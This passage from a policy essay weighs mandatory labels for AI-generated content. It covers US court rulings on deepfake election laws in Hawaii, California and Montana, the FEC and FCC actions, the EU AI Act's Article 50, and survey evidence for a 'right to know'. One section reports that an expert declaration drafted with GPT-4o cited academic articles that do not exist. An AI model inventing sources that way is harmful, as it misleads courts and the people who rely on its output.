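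"Potentially real" is a low standard, closer to requiring a plausible mechanism than a documented incident, though the state needs more than its own assertion. The harm from the teleshopping video with synthetic customers would probably meet it, because viewers who take the customers for real buyers are misled about the reason to buy, much as readers of Zauderer's advertisement were misled about costs. A short notice that AI generated the customers would also be a plain statement of fact.

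Intermediate scrutiny is stricter and covers most other regulation of commercial speech. California's glyphosate warning failed it. The state needs a substantial interest and must show that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it. It does not need experimental evidence. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that kept lawyers from writing to accident victims for the first 30 days. The state's bar association had submitted a survey, newspaper editorials and complaints from the public, and the Court noted that it had accepted studies and anecdotes from other places before.

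Courts apply a test called exacting scrutiny to rules requiring disclosure of who pays for political advertising. The test requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring certain television ads to show on screen, for at least four seconds, who was responsible for them.

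Other duties on political speech usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Even then, courts have sometimes accepted common sense as evidence. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed Tennessee to ban campaigning within 100 feet of polling stations, largely because of the long history of voter intimidation. The Court demanded stronger evidence in 2011, when California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies found a correlation between playing the games and aggression, but the effects were about as large as those of watching cartoons. The Court ruled that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

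| Test | Usual subject | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial notices in commerce | A reasonable link to a state interest, a harm that is potentially real, and no undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Most other regulation of commercial speech | A substantial interest, a real harm, and a rule that materially reduces it |
| Exacting scrutiny | Who pays for political ads | A substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest |
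| Strict scrutiny | Most other duties on political speech | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |

Researchers found that fabricated scandals presented as deepfake videos affected people, but not consistently more than plain text did. The video game studies had a similar weakness. Such evidence could satisfy *Zauderer* and still fail strict scrutiny.

Courts have recently let California require companies to disclose some facts. A district court refused to block a law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. The AI company xAI is challenging that decision, and the state has asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to uphold it, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit has also let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations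 and purchased energy. But it temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A company can know its own fuel use more easily than its indirect emissions or future risks, and it usually knows whether it used AI to make a video.

### Hawaii's disclaimer

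On 30 January 2026, three days before Hawaii's restrictions on election deepfakes were due to resume for the year, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently barred the state from enforcing them. She gave her reasons in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*.

The law, Act 191, applied from February until the general election in even-numbered years. It prohibited distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote. The media had to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure, and had to show someone saying or doing something they never said or did, convincingly enough that a reasonable viewer would believe it. A first violation was a petty misdemeanour, and the people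 depicted could sue for damages.

Distributors could avoid all this by adding a disclaimer. It had to state that technical means had manipulated the media and that the appearance, speech or conduct shown did not occur, so it was both a process label and a statement about truth. In a video, it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Audio needed a spoken notice at the beginning and end. Anyone who had edited existing footage also had to direct viewers to the original.

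Suppose a video shows "Vote Smith" in letters a tenth of the screen's height, spanning half its width. At that size, a full line holds about 20 characters, so the sentence "This video has been manipulated by technical means and depicts speech that did not occur" takes five lines. It would cover about half the height of the picture for the whole video, whereas the sponsor's name in *Citizens United* had to appear for four seconds.

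The plaintiffs were the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of the governor holding signs, one reading "Satire and parody require labels." Nobody had prosecuted either of them. Park let them sue anyway, because American courts don't make speakers break a law before they challenge it. The plaintiffs only had to show a realistic danger of enforcement, and the state had never promised not to enforce the law against them.

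So O'Brien could win a case about a harm that had not yet happened to her, while the state had to meet a far higher standard for the harm it feared. The difference is deliberate, because American courts regard silencing political speech as a worse mistake than lacking a protective rule. In the earlier formula, this makes *N* much larger than *M*.

### Why the lack of documented harm was not decisive

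In considering whether Act 191 fell within the traditional exceptions to free speech, such as fraud and defamation, Park wrote that it required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm. Those exceptions usually require actual harm, so the law had to pass strict scrutiny. Later in the order she also found it too vague, partly because speakers would have to guess how much risk was too much.

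But Park did not reject the law for lack of documented incidents. The record did not show whether Hawaii's legislators had considered any example of a deepfake affecting an election. She still accepted their interest in protecting elections as compelling, relying on studies cited by the state's experts, which indicated that deepfakes can reduce trust in news and confuse voters. She did not accept the legislators' claim that deepfakes lead to electoral violence, which nothing in the record seemed to support.

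The state lost because it could not show that milder measures, such as counter-speech (rebuttals and fact-checks), would fail. R. Michael Alvarez, the political scientist who also testified for California, argued that deepfakes are realistic, memorable and quick to spread, so corrections come too late. Christopher Lucas, the plaintiffs' expert, replied that the same is true of written falsehoods and that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce their spread. Park found counter-speech a viable alternative "[d]espite the competing evidence".

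The other was education. Both experts thought that people with better media literacy are less likely to believe deepfakes. Alvarez objected mainly that teaching those skills to an electorate would take more resources than a ban. Park replied that, under *NIFLA*, a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency."

Park's evidence for the alternatives was not especially strong. Media-literate people recognise more fakes, but that does not show that a government campaign would make voters media-literate before an election. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a general reminder about deepfakes also made a genuine recording less persuasive, which suggests a campaign could have a side effect. A legislator comparing a label with a campaign would want to know how much each one helps, but Park did not need to know, because the state had the burden of proof and any serious doubt counted against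 it.

Hawaii also failed to show that its existing laws were inadequate, and Park noted that it had introduced no evidence on the matter. Its election fraud statute already covered false claims about when and where to vote or about a candidate's withdrawal, and the state conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted would also be defamation. The state might have argued that a defamation suit can take years while a campaign lasts months, or that an anonymous forger is hard to sue. The second argument would also have counted against the disclaimer, since an anonymous forger is equally hard to punish for omitting it.

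Act 191 was also unusually broad. It covered any "digital technology", which could include an ordinary photo editor, and the state's lawyer conceded that it applied to a private message seen by one person. A narrower law might have done better in court, but the judge's treatment of the disclaimer would still have been an obstacle. Under a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, even a pure transparency measure faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

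### California's two laws

Park borrowed several of her arguments from *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Christopher Kohls had made a video in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, and California's governor said such videos should be illegal. In September 2024 the state enacted AB 2839, which covered people who distribute election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which covered large platforms. Kohls sued the same day, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended most of AB 2839 two weeks later.

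In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California made that result permanent for the plaintiffs in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). AB 2839 banned deceptive election content that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate. It exempted parody only if the creator added a notice that the content "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody".

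California's legislative record was stronger than Hawaii's because it cited actual deepfakes, including the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. Mendez accepted these as examples that "have deceived voters". That went beyond the evidence, since nobody knows how many voters believed the call. He still ruled against the law because he thought California could have used defamation and privacy law, paid for education, or relied on fact-checking tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts. He also suggested narrower laws, such as a ban on false statements about the time and place of voting.

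California argued that the parody notice deserved the same milder test as sponsorship disclosures in campaign finance law. Mendez rejected the comparison because satire is creative work. The notice was also so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." When the state offered to drop the rule on letter size, he answered that satire would still need a label while fakes meant to deceive would not. His reasoning doesn't settle whether courts would uphold a modest label on all realistic fakes in paid political ads, and defenders of such a label have a reasonable argument under *Citizens United*.

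EPIC supported California in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), but Mendez noted that EPIC had conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than laws against impersonating officials or misusing someone's likeness.

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes and label others. Mendez blocked it on the separate ground that federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. The briefs concern only AB 2655, so even a reversal would not revive the parody notice. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers, listed no ruling on the appeal as of August 2026.

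The plaintiffs' main submission, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), attacks the evidence of harm more directly than either judge did. It argues that California never proved that the content had deceived "a single voter". It also cites Lucas's view that the effects of deepfakes are small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text, and Alvarez's admission that research on them is limited. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) also supports the plaintiffs.

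Lucas also argued that a ban on deepfakes could give people "a false sense of security" about political information, because no ban catches everything. The objection applies almost unchanged to labels that reach only some fakes. Mendez decided the AB 2655 case on the platforms' immunity, so he never had to assess this objection.

The same brief describes an incentive to label too much. Rumble, a video platform, receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and reviews it by hand. It would have had 36 hours to deal with a report and would have faced penalties only for labelling too little. Like the Californian garage owner who puts up a warning sign to be safe, it would have had good reason to label anything doubtful.

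### An injunction for two plaintiffs in Montana

Montana's law is closer to a pure labelling rule. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), it requires a disclaimer on AI-generated election ads within 60 days of an election if they depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. In *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications*, the Montana Legislature gives as one reason that AI content "may be used" to spread misinformation at unprecedented speed. This is the kind of mechanism Alvarez described in California.

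A committee called Accountability in State Government altered photographs of candidates for campaign flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices opened investigations. In May 2026, the committee and Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sued over the state's law on AI-generated political content. In KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*, the law's sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, defended it by saying it "just requires disclosure."

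Shortly before the hearing, the commissioner announced that he would drop the complaints. In *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute called this an attempt to avoid a ruling. Judge Susan Watters ruled anyway, on 16 September. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that she found protecting elections to be a compelling interest, but held that the law discriminates by content and viewpoint and is not narrowly tailored. As in the other two states, the evidence of harm was enough to establish the state's interest, but the law failed on tailoring.

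Watters protected only the plaintiffs, citing a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limits injunctions covering people who have not sued. Her order is also preliminary, so she found the law probably unconstitutional but did not strike it down. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, reports that the order cleared the way for the committee's planned general election advertising. Every other campaign in Montana was still subject to the rule. This is awkward for voters because someone who knew about the law would have had more reason to trust an unlabelled picture, while one committee had a court's permission to send altered pictures without a label.

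### An expert with invented sources

In a similar case in Minnesota, the state's evidence was discredited before the judge could weigh it. Kohls and a state legislator had challenged a law that makes some election deepfakes a crime. Minnesota relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, but the declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Judging by its title, one of the invented articles was about how deepfake videos influence political attitudes and behaviour, an effect that states have struggled to prove.

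Hancock said that he had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and had missed the errors. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was unintentional, but in January 2025 she excluded the declaration and refused to let him submit a corrected version. She wrote that the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court.

The incident is embarrassing but proves little about deepfakes, since Hancock could have cited real studies. It also didn't decide the dispute at that stage, because Provinzino refused to suspend the law for other reasons, including the legislator's delay in suing. But the incident does show why a lawmaker should not accept an expert's conclusion in place of the studies behind it. Alvarez's declarations survived in California and Hawaii because the judges could check the basis for them, including his candid statements about how little research there was.

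### Two federal agencies in 2024

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, took a position close to the one that critics of early action recommend. In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked it to clarify by regulation that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deceptive AI ads. The ban stops candidates from posing as their opponents in damaging ways. In September 2024 the FEC declined to start making new rules. It instead issued an interpretation that the ban applies whatever technology someone uses, and left individual cases for later. Its chairman, Sean Cooksey, had argued that the agency should wait for Congress and study how campaigns actually use AI.

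The interpretation clarified the law at almost no cost, but it did not help voters recognise a fake. The ban is also narrow, dealing with a candidate who pretends to speak for a rival's campaign. It may not cover an ad that openly comes from one side and attributes invented words to the other candidate, and outside groups sponsored much of the AI advertising in 2026. The FEC's reason for waiting no longer holds, because campaigns have now shown how they use AI on a large scale.

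The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, wanted to act earlier. In July 2024 it proposed that radio, television, cable and satellite companies ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if so, announce this on air and record it in their public files. The proposal did not ban anything, and the label was purely a process label because it did not depend on whether the ad was deceptive. The FCC's evidence mostly described what AI could do in an election, with the New Hampshire robocall as an example.

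FCC commissioner Brendan Carr objected that viewers would see a notice on a television ad but none on the same ad online, where the FCC could not require one. This applies the false-reassurance argument to the limits of an agency's authority. It is a good argument for a rule covering both, which only Congress could have passed, but a weaker one for having no rule. The FCC did not adopt the proposal before the 2024 election, and Carr became its chairman in January 2025.

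### What the European Commission relied on

European lawmakers, not a judge, decided whether Article 50 of the AI Act was justified. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it published an impact assessment that set out the problem, compared policy options and estimated their costs. More than 1,200 people and organisations had answered its earlier consultation on AI. An internal review board rejected a first draft of the assessment in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021.

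The Commission's assessment mostly covered high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. It gave much less attention to the transparency duties, partly because the Commission considered them light. The Commission argued for labelling deepfakes mainly by explaining how they could manipulate people. Trials of labels played no comparable part in its argument, and it did not focus on the risk that labels could make people trust unlabelled fakes more. Of the four kinds of proof that critics may want, the Commission offered a plausible mechanism.

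The impact assessment also predated much of the final law. The 2021 proposal included a duty to disclose deepfakes, but it did not require providers to mark everything their systems generate, or publishers to label AI-written text on matters of public interest. Legislators added those duties during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The widest obligation in Article 50 therefore became law without an impact assessment that covered it. This was a procedural weakness, but it matters less for machine-readable marks than it would have for visible labels, because marks cannot mislead viewers who never see them.

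### Precaution in the EU courts

If someone challenged Article 50, the nearest thing to an EU standard of proof for early action would come from *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, decided in 2002. The Council of the EU had withdrawn permission to use virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make farm animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk.

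The court upheld the withdrawal. It held that the precautionary principle lets the institutions act before it is fully apparent that a risk is real and serious. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on conjecture. The data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, and the institutions must assess the science as thoroughly as they can. They may depart from their own committee's opinion if they give reasons of at least comparable scientific weight, and the court thought the Council had done so.

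Under both *Pfizer* and *Ibanez*, a government may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, but it does not need full proof of harm. Either court would probably find that the risk from AI fakes meets this standard, because people have lost money to them and experiments show that they can change what viewers believe.

The results differ because the courts then review the choice of measure differently. The EU court asks whether the institutions made a manifest error or chose a manifestly inappropriate measure. EU law also requires the least onerous of several suitable measures, which resembles strict scrutiny, but the judges leave most of the comparison to the legislature. An American judge applying strict scrutiny makes the state prove that the alternatives would fail.

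Suppose the experts leave a judge 55% sure that a label protects voters better than an education campaign would, though no court uses such a figure. Under strict scrutiny the state would very probably lose, because the Supreme Court rejected ambiguous proof like this in the video game case. Under *Pfizer* the state would win comfortably, and might win even at 40%, since a reasonable person could still prefer the label.

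US and EU courts have differed even over commercial warnings. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city's own evidence suggested that warnings half that size would work. In 2016 the EU's highest court upheld warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. This is partly because smoking is far more dangerous than sugary drinks, and partly because the EU judges required only that the legislature's choice be reasonable.

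*Pfizer* is still an imperfect guide to Article 50. The EU courts developed the precautionary principle for health and the environment, while the AI Act is mainly a law about the internal market. Deepfakes can also be political expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, so a court would probably look harder at a label on satire than at a ban on a feed additive such as virginiamycin. Article 50's lighter duty for evidently artistic and satirical works would help defend the law, because it partly addresses Mendez's complaint that a label kills the joke.

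The judgment also treated precaution as provisional, to be reconsidered as the science develops. The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate, by August 2028, the list of systems covered by Article 50. That review will be much more useful if someone has measured the labels' effects by then.

### Lawful rules and justified rules

Neither kind of court asks quite the question that a lawmaker has to answer. A rule can pass *Pfizer* even if false reassurance cancels its benefits, as long as this was not plain when the legislature acted. American tar ratings lasted 42 years, and no court case went against them for failing to protect smokers. Park and Mendez found that the states had not ruled out other ways of achieving what disclaimers are meant to achieve, but a disclaimer could still be the best way.

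Part of the disagreement is about values, which evidence cannot settle. A country that considers a few compelled words in an advertisement a minor burden can reasonably require a label based on evidence that would never satisfy an American court. Someone who believes the state should not dictate any part of a political message will reject the same label even if trials show that it works. Neither can cite a judgment as if it were a study, because a ruling that strikes down a label is evidence about one country's law, and the EU's requirement is evidence that a legislature was persuaded.

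The legal tests can push lawmakers towards less effective labels. Courts tolerate small notices and object to large ones, and Mendez's main practical complaint was about a notice that filled the screen. But of the designs that Lockhart and Tessono tested, only the full-screen label reduced exposure to the content. A label small enough to be lawful on political speech may therefore not protect anyone.

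San Francisco lost its case because its own research pointed to a smaller warning that would work. A legislature could commission the same kind of comparison before it votes. Researchers would show people a fake with labels of several sizes, then record what they believe about that fake and about unlabelled content shown afterwards. The smallest size that works would be the easiest to defend in court, and if no size works, the legislature would learn that before anyone sued.

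## Surveys and the claim of a right to know

Some defenders of labels would want them even if such a study found that no label size changed what viewers believe. They hold that people are entitled to know when a machine made what they are looking at, even if not knowing harms no one. They therefore don't need to estimate *p*, and they consider the critics' demand for proof of harm irrelevant. They usually support the claim of a right to know with evidence that the public wants labels.

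### What people say they want

YouGov surveyed nearly 10,000 consumers for Meltwater, a company that sells media monitoring to brands. Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026) reports that 86% wanted AI-generated content disclosed. Marketing-Interactive's *AI use rises, but so do trust demands from Singaporeans* reports that the survey covered Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and that 84% of Singaporeans said clear labelling was important. Lockhart and Tessono cite a 2024 survey in which 82% of Canadian residents wanted platforms to label synthetic media and deepfakes. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026) describes a survey in which 93% of American consumers thought companies should tell viewers if they use AI to make a film or television show.

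In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 5,023 American adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to them to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, video and text, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could. This gap is a better argument for labels than the demand alone, because people want to know something they doubt they can find out by looking, and the detection experiments suggest they are right to doubt it.

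People can think labels are important without wanting a law to require them. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* (2025) asked 1,509 American adults whether they favoured "requiring clear labels when content has been generated or heavily modified by AI". Of these, 71% were in favour, 6% were opposed and the rest were neutral or unsure. So a large majority supports a legal duty too, at least among Americans.

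### Why nearly any label polls well

None of these questions mentioned a cost. In January 2015, Jayson Lusk's Food Demand Survey at Oklahoma State University asked Americans about mandatory labels on food containing DNA. About 80% were in favour, nearly as many as wanted labels on genetically engineered food. Almost all food from plants and animals contains DNA, so most food in a shop would need the label. Many respondents probably took the question as a hint that DNA was something to worry about, and had no reason to say no.

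A poll also doesn't measure how much people care about labelling. The EU has about 450 million people, so a labelling rule that cost €450 million a year would be worth the money only if they valued it at an average of at least €1 each a year. An 86% majority could support the rule whether that average was €5 or a tenth of a cent.

In May 2026 Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether campaigns should have to disclose that they used AI to write, edit or generate messages. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that 73.7% answered "Yes, always", while only 8.0% wanted disclosure just for misleading content. This is weak evidence against FEDMA's view that the duty should depend on deception. The question did not mention that labels on harmless content might make people ignore other labels or trust unlabelled fakes, so even someone who worries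 only about deception could choose "always" without seeing a drawback.

Cass Sunstein, in a 2017 essay on mandatory labels for genetically modified food, thinks that regulators should in principle measure the value of a label by what people would pay for the information. He explains that this is hard in practice because people may not know what information is worth to them before they have it. American officials ran into a similar problem with meat labels. In one survey they reviewed, 71% to 73% of consumers said they would pay to know which country their food came from. The officials doubted this figure because people tend to overstate what they will pay. A federal court later remarked that a yes on a survey "doesn't cost a nickel".

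### Whether people use the information

If people valued the information as much as they say, we might expect them to notice it and act on it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. While 77% said they used the news daily, only 19% said they saw AI labels on news daily, and another 9% weekly. The daily figure ranged from 6% in the United Kingdom to 33% in Japan. These figures are low partly because publishers label little and partly because readers overlook or forget labels, but the survey can't separate the two causes.

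Lockhart and Tessono's experiment comes closer to doing so, because the researchers knew what each person had been shown. They asked participants whether the labelling had effectively told them that posts were AI-generated. In the group with a small label, 39% said yes, the same share as in the group with no label. In the group with a full-screen label, 60% said yes. People may sincerely want a label and still not notice whether they have been given one.

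People can also want the information without intending to use it. In Verasight's 2026 survey, 44.3% said that learning of a campaign's use of AI for websites, advertising and canvassing scripts would make no difference to their support for the candidate. The other 55.7% said their support would change, so at least 18% of respondents wanted disclosure every time although it would not affect their vote, at least for materials of this kind. The survey equally supports a defender's view that these respondents want disclosure on principle and a critic's view that they said yes because it required nothing of them.

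Behaviour does not always contradict the surveys, however. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (2025) reports that 56% of Americans would feel less confident about an informative news article after learning that AI wrote it, and 7% would feel more confident. In the British experiment, the label on a mock BBC article lowered its perceived accuracy by only about 0.16 points on average. The average would fall by about that much if 56% of readers lowered their rating by a third of a point and 7% raised it by as much, so many people may react as they predict, but mildly.

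### Being misled as a wrong in itself

Popularity cannot establish a right to know where content comes from, so that right needs a separate argument. People who had such a right would have it even if only 10% of them cared. If there is no such right, an 86% majority shows only a preference, which a legislature may weigh against others.

Suppose a widow receives a long, tender letter from her late husband's colleague and later learns that a chatbot wrote it from a one-line prompt. The letter comforted her and led her to no bad decision. Many people would still say that the colleague had wronged her, since much of what she valued was that somebody had taken the trouble to write it. A similar argument applies to consent, because a viewer who lets the teleshopping customers persuade her has agreed to hear from buyers but is hearing a script.

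The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against deception about origin in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (The Atlantic, May 2023). He wrote that we can hardly help treating anything that converses sensibly as a person, and that companies exploit this habit when they let software pass for people. He compared such software to forged money and wanted the law to punish both those who make counterfeit people and those who pass them on. He also proposed a watermark, modelled on the pattern in banknotes that stops photocopiers from copying them, so that phones and computers could warn their users when they encounter a counterfeit person.

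Dennett's comparison with money is a good one, because a shopkeeper who unknowingly accepts a forged note and spends it has been cheated even though he has lost nothing. But the main reason to punish forgers is that forgery destroys confidence in money, and Dennett likewise feared that counterfeit people would destroy the trust on which democracy depends. His argument is therefore partly a prediction of harm, and a critic can ask for evidence. Because it concerns things that pass for people, it is a strong argument for telling someone that she is talking to a chatbot and a fairly strong one for labelling AI-generated customers, but it does not obviously extend to an AI-generated sunset.

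### Objections to the right

The widow's letter gave a false impression about something she cared about, but plenty of AI content neither misleads people nor concerns anything they care about. Few readers of a bus timetable, for example, have a view on who typed it. Helberger and colleagues, reviewing the research, report that labels do not much reduce enjoyment of light entertainment but make people rate news and political content as lower in quality, regardless of its accuracy.

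That reaction is the basis of another objection. Officials could require notices about thousands of facts, so when they require one, shoppers may infer that the fact matters. Sunstein worried that mandatory labels would lead people to think genetically modified food is unsafe, contrary to the scientific consensus. Vermont's experience suggests that this fear was exaggerated for food, but there is more support for it with AI images, where labels made people less likely to believe true claims. Accurate labels on the images led viewers to false conclusions about the events. Anyone who thinks that misleading people is wrong in itself has to count this against labels.

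False reassurance counts against it in the same way. Suppose 30 of 100 posts are AI-made and 9 of those are labelled. A viewer who assumes that people made every unlabelled post is now wrong about 21 posts, down from 30 before labelling. But a viewer who used to suspend judgement about all the posts goes from no false beliefs about origin to 21 if she starts to take unlabelled posts for human work. Many people are probably like her, since the Reuters Institute found that most people think they come across unlabelled AI content on news sites at least some of the time. So the right-to-know position doesn't need *p*, but it still depends on coverage and on how labels affect people's beliefs about unlabelled content.

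Speakers have claims too. A student with dyslexia who uses AI to correct her spelling may not want to explain why, and a label that covers any use of AI would force her to reveal her dyslexia or look like a cheat. Novelists don't have to say how much their editors rewrote. A company selling a product has a much weaker claim, since its main reason for silence may be that customers would object if they knew.

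### Milk, meat and the reasons behind curiosity

American courts have had to decide whether the public's wish to know is enough to justify a compulsory label. In 1994 Vermont required shops to label milk from cows treated with rBST, a synthetic growth hormone that increases milk yield. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had concluded that the milk was safe, and no test could distinguish it from other milk. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont in *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy* (1995), the state relied on consumer interest and the public's "right to know", and did not claim that health or safety had prompted the law. The court let the law stand for the time being.

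In August 1996 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers Vermont, reversed that decision by 2–1, according to *Milk hormone labelling law enjoined by appellate court* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1996). The majority held that "consumer curiosity" was not a strong enough interest to compel even an accurate statement. If it were, the judges reasoned, states could require producers to disclose what grain each herd ate or how old the cattle were at slaughter. Consumers who cared could buy from producers who volunteered the information.

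Judge Leval, dissenting in *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy*, argued that Vermonters had better reasons than curiosity for wanting to know, including fears for their long-term health, for small dairy farms and for the cows. The hormone's packaging carried a warning about udder infections. In his view, the FDA's approval did not make the health worry unreasonable, because regulators miss things. Of 198 drugs that the agency approved between 1976 and 1985, 102 were later found to have serious risks. He thought the producers' real aim was to conceal their use of the hormone.

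Much of Leval's dissent is therefore an argument from possible harm, and the judges disagreed largely over whether to consider the reasons behind a popular wish. When Vermont passed its law on genetically engineered food in 2014, legislators wrote down their reasons. Public Citizen's *Grocery Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* notes that they cited public demand, deception, health risks, religious practice and the environment. The district court declined to block the law, and the trade groups appealed.

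In *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014), the full D.C. Circuit upheld federal rules requiring meat labels to say where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, as in "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". The meat industry called the government's interest "idle curiosity". The court held that the lenient *Zauderer* test can apply even when a notice, like this one, does not prevent deception. The judges thought the government's interest substantial for several reasons combined. Congress had required labels of origin on various goods since 1890, consumers had shown interest in them for food, and in an outbreak of disease people could avoid meat from one country without giving up all meat.

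The court left open whether a weaker interest would have been enough, and the judges disagreed so much about compelled disclosure that Tushnet (2014), in *COOL story, part 1*, describes "deep divides" among them. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed with the result but wrote that an interest in giving consumers information was not enough, because it would justify any disclosure rule. So neither court accepted a right to know as sufficient on its own. The meat labels were upheld because people had long-standing and understandable reasons for wanting them.

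The surveys that found country-of-origin labels on meat popular had left out the costs. Canada and Mexico challenged the labels at the World Trade Organization, which in 2015 authorised about $1 billion a year in retaliatory tariffs. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork that December.

AI labels have far less than 125 years of history, but people have reasons for wanting them. One reason is roughly like the one in the disease outbreak. When a fake of some event is circulating, readers who can tell which pictures are synthetic don't have to distrust all of them.

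### All AI content, or only some

If the right to know depends on people having reasons to care, it should cover only content they would treat differently if they knew its origin. Pew asked people to imagine liking something, learning from it or being helped by it, and then discovering that AI was responsible.

| What AI made or did | Would react less favourably | No change | Would react more favourably |
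|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a local candidate's speech | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| Wrote a news article | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| Made a painting | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| Answered a customer's questions online | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| Created a song | 38% | 58% | 3% |

Advertising belongs somewhere in the middle of this list. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 49% viewed AI-made ads negatively and 19% positively.

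These answers fit Article 50 badly, because its exemption for reviewed text covers a news article that an editor has checked, and probably a candidate's published speech too. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to keep false claims out of print, but much less sense if readers are entitled to know who wrote what they read, because an editor's check doesn't change who wrote it. Human oversight doesn't reassure many readers either. The Reuters Institute found that only 21% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight, compared with 12% for news made entirely by AI and 62% for news made entirely by a journalist. Article 50 is too narrow for text as a right-to-know rule, but easier to defend as a rule against deception.

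A test based on whether people would choose differently also needs a cut-off. Most people would like the song just as much, but 38% would not, and among adults under 30 the figure is 53%. Even a small minority can care deeply, as Jewish shoppers who keep kosher do. Voluntary certification serves them well because producers have a reason to advertise it, so the Second Circuit's advice to buy from producers who volunteer information works in such cases. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers can then learn from a seller's silence, because they assume that a seller who could prove something good about a product would do so.

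For AI content, this would mean labelling human work and treating everything else as possibly synthetic, so that people would not wrongly assume unlabelled content was made by a human. But human work is much harder to certify than a kosher kitchen, and anyone can type "made by a human". Until human work can be reliably certified, requiring those who use AI to disclose it is easier to justify than the milk ruling suggests, because the market cannot supply the information on its own.

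The right to know therefore supports visible labels where content gives a false impression of its origin and many people would act differently if they knew where it came from. This covers synthetic customers and invented speeches attributed to real candidates, but not a decorative background. Anyone who wants all AI content labelled, whatever the audience's purpose, has to explain why the same right doesn't cover the work of ghostwriters and photo editors.

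People who care how content was made could find out from a machine-readable mark, without a notice that everyone else has to read. But the mark helps them only if they can check it, and ordinary readers still have no access to the detector for Claude's text watermark.
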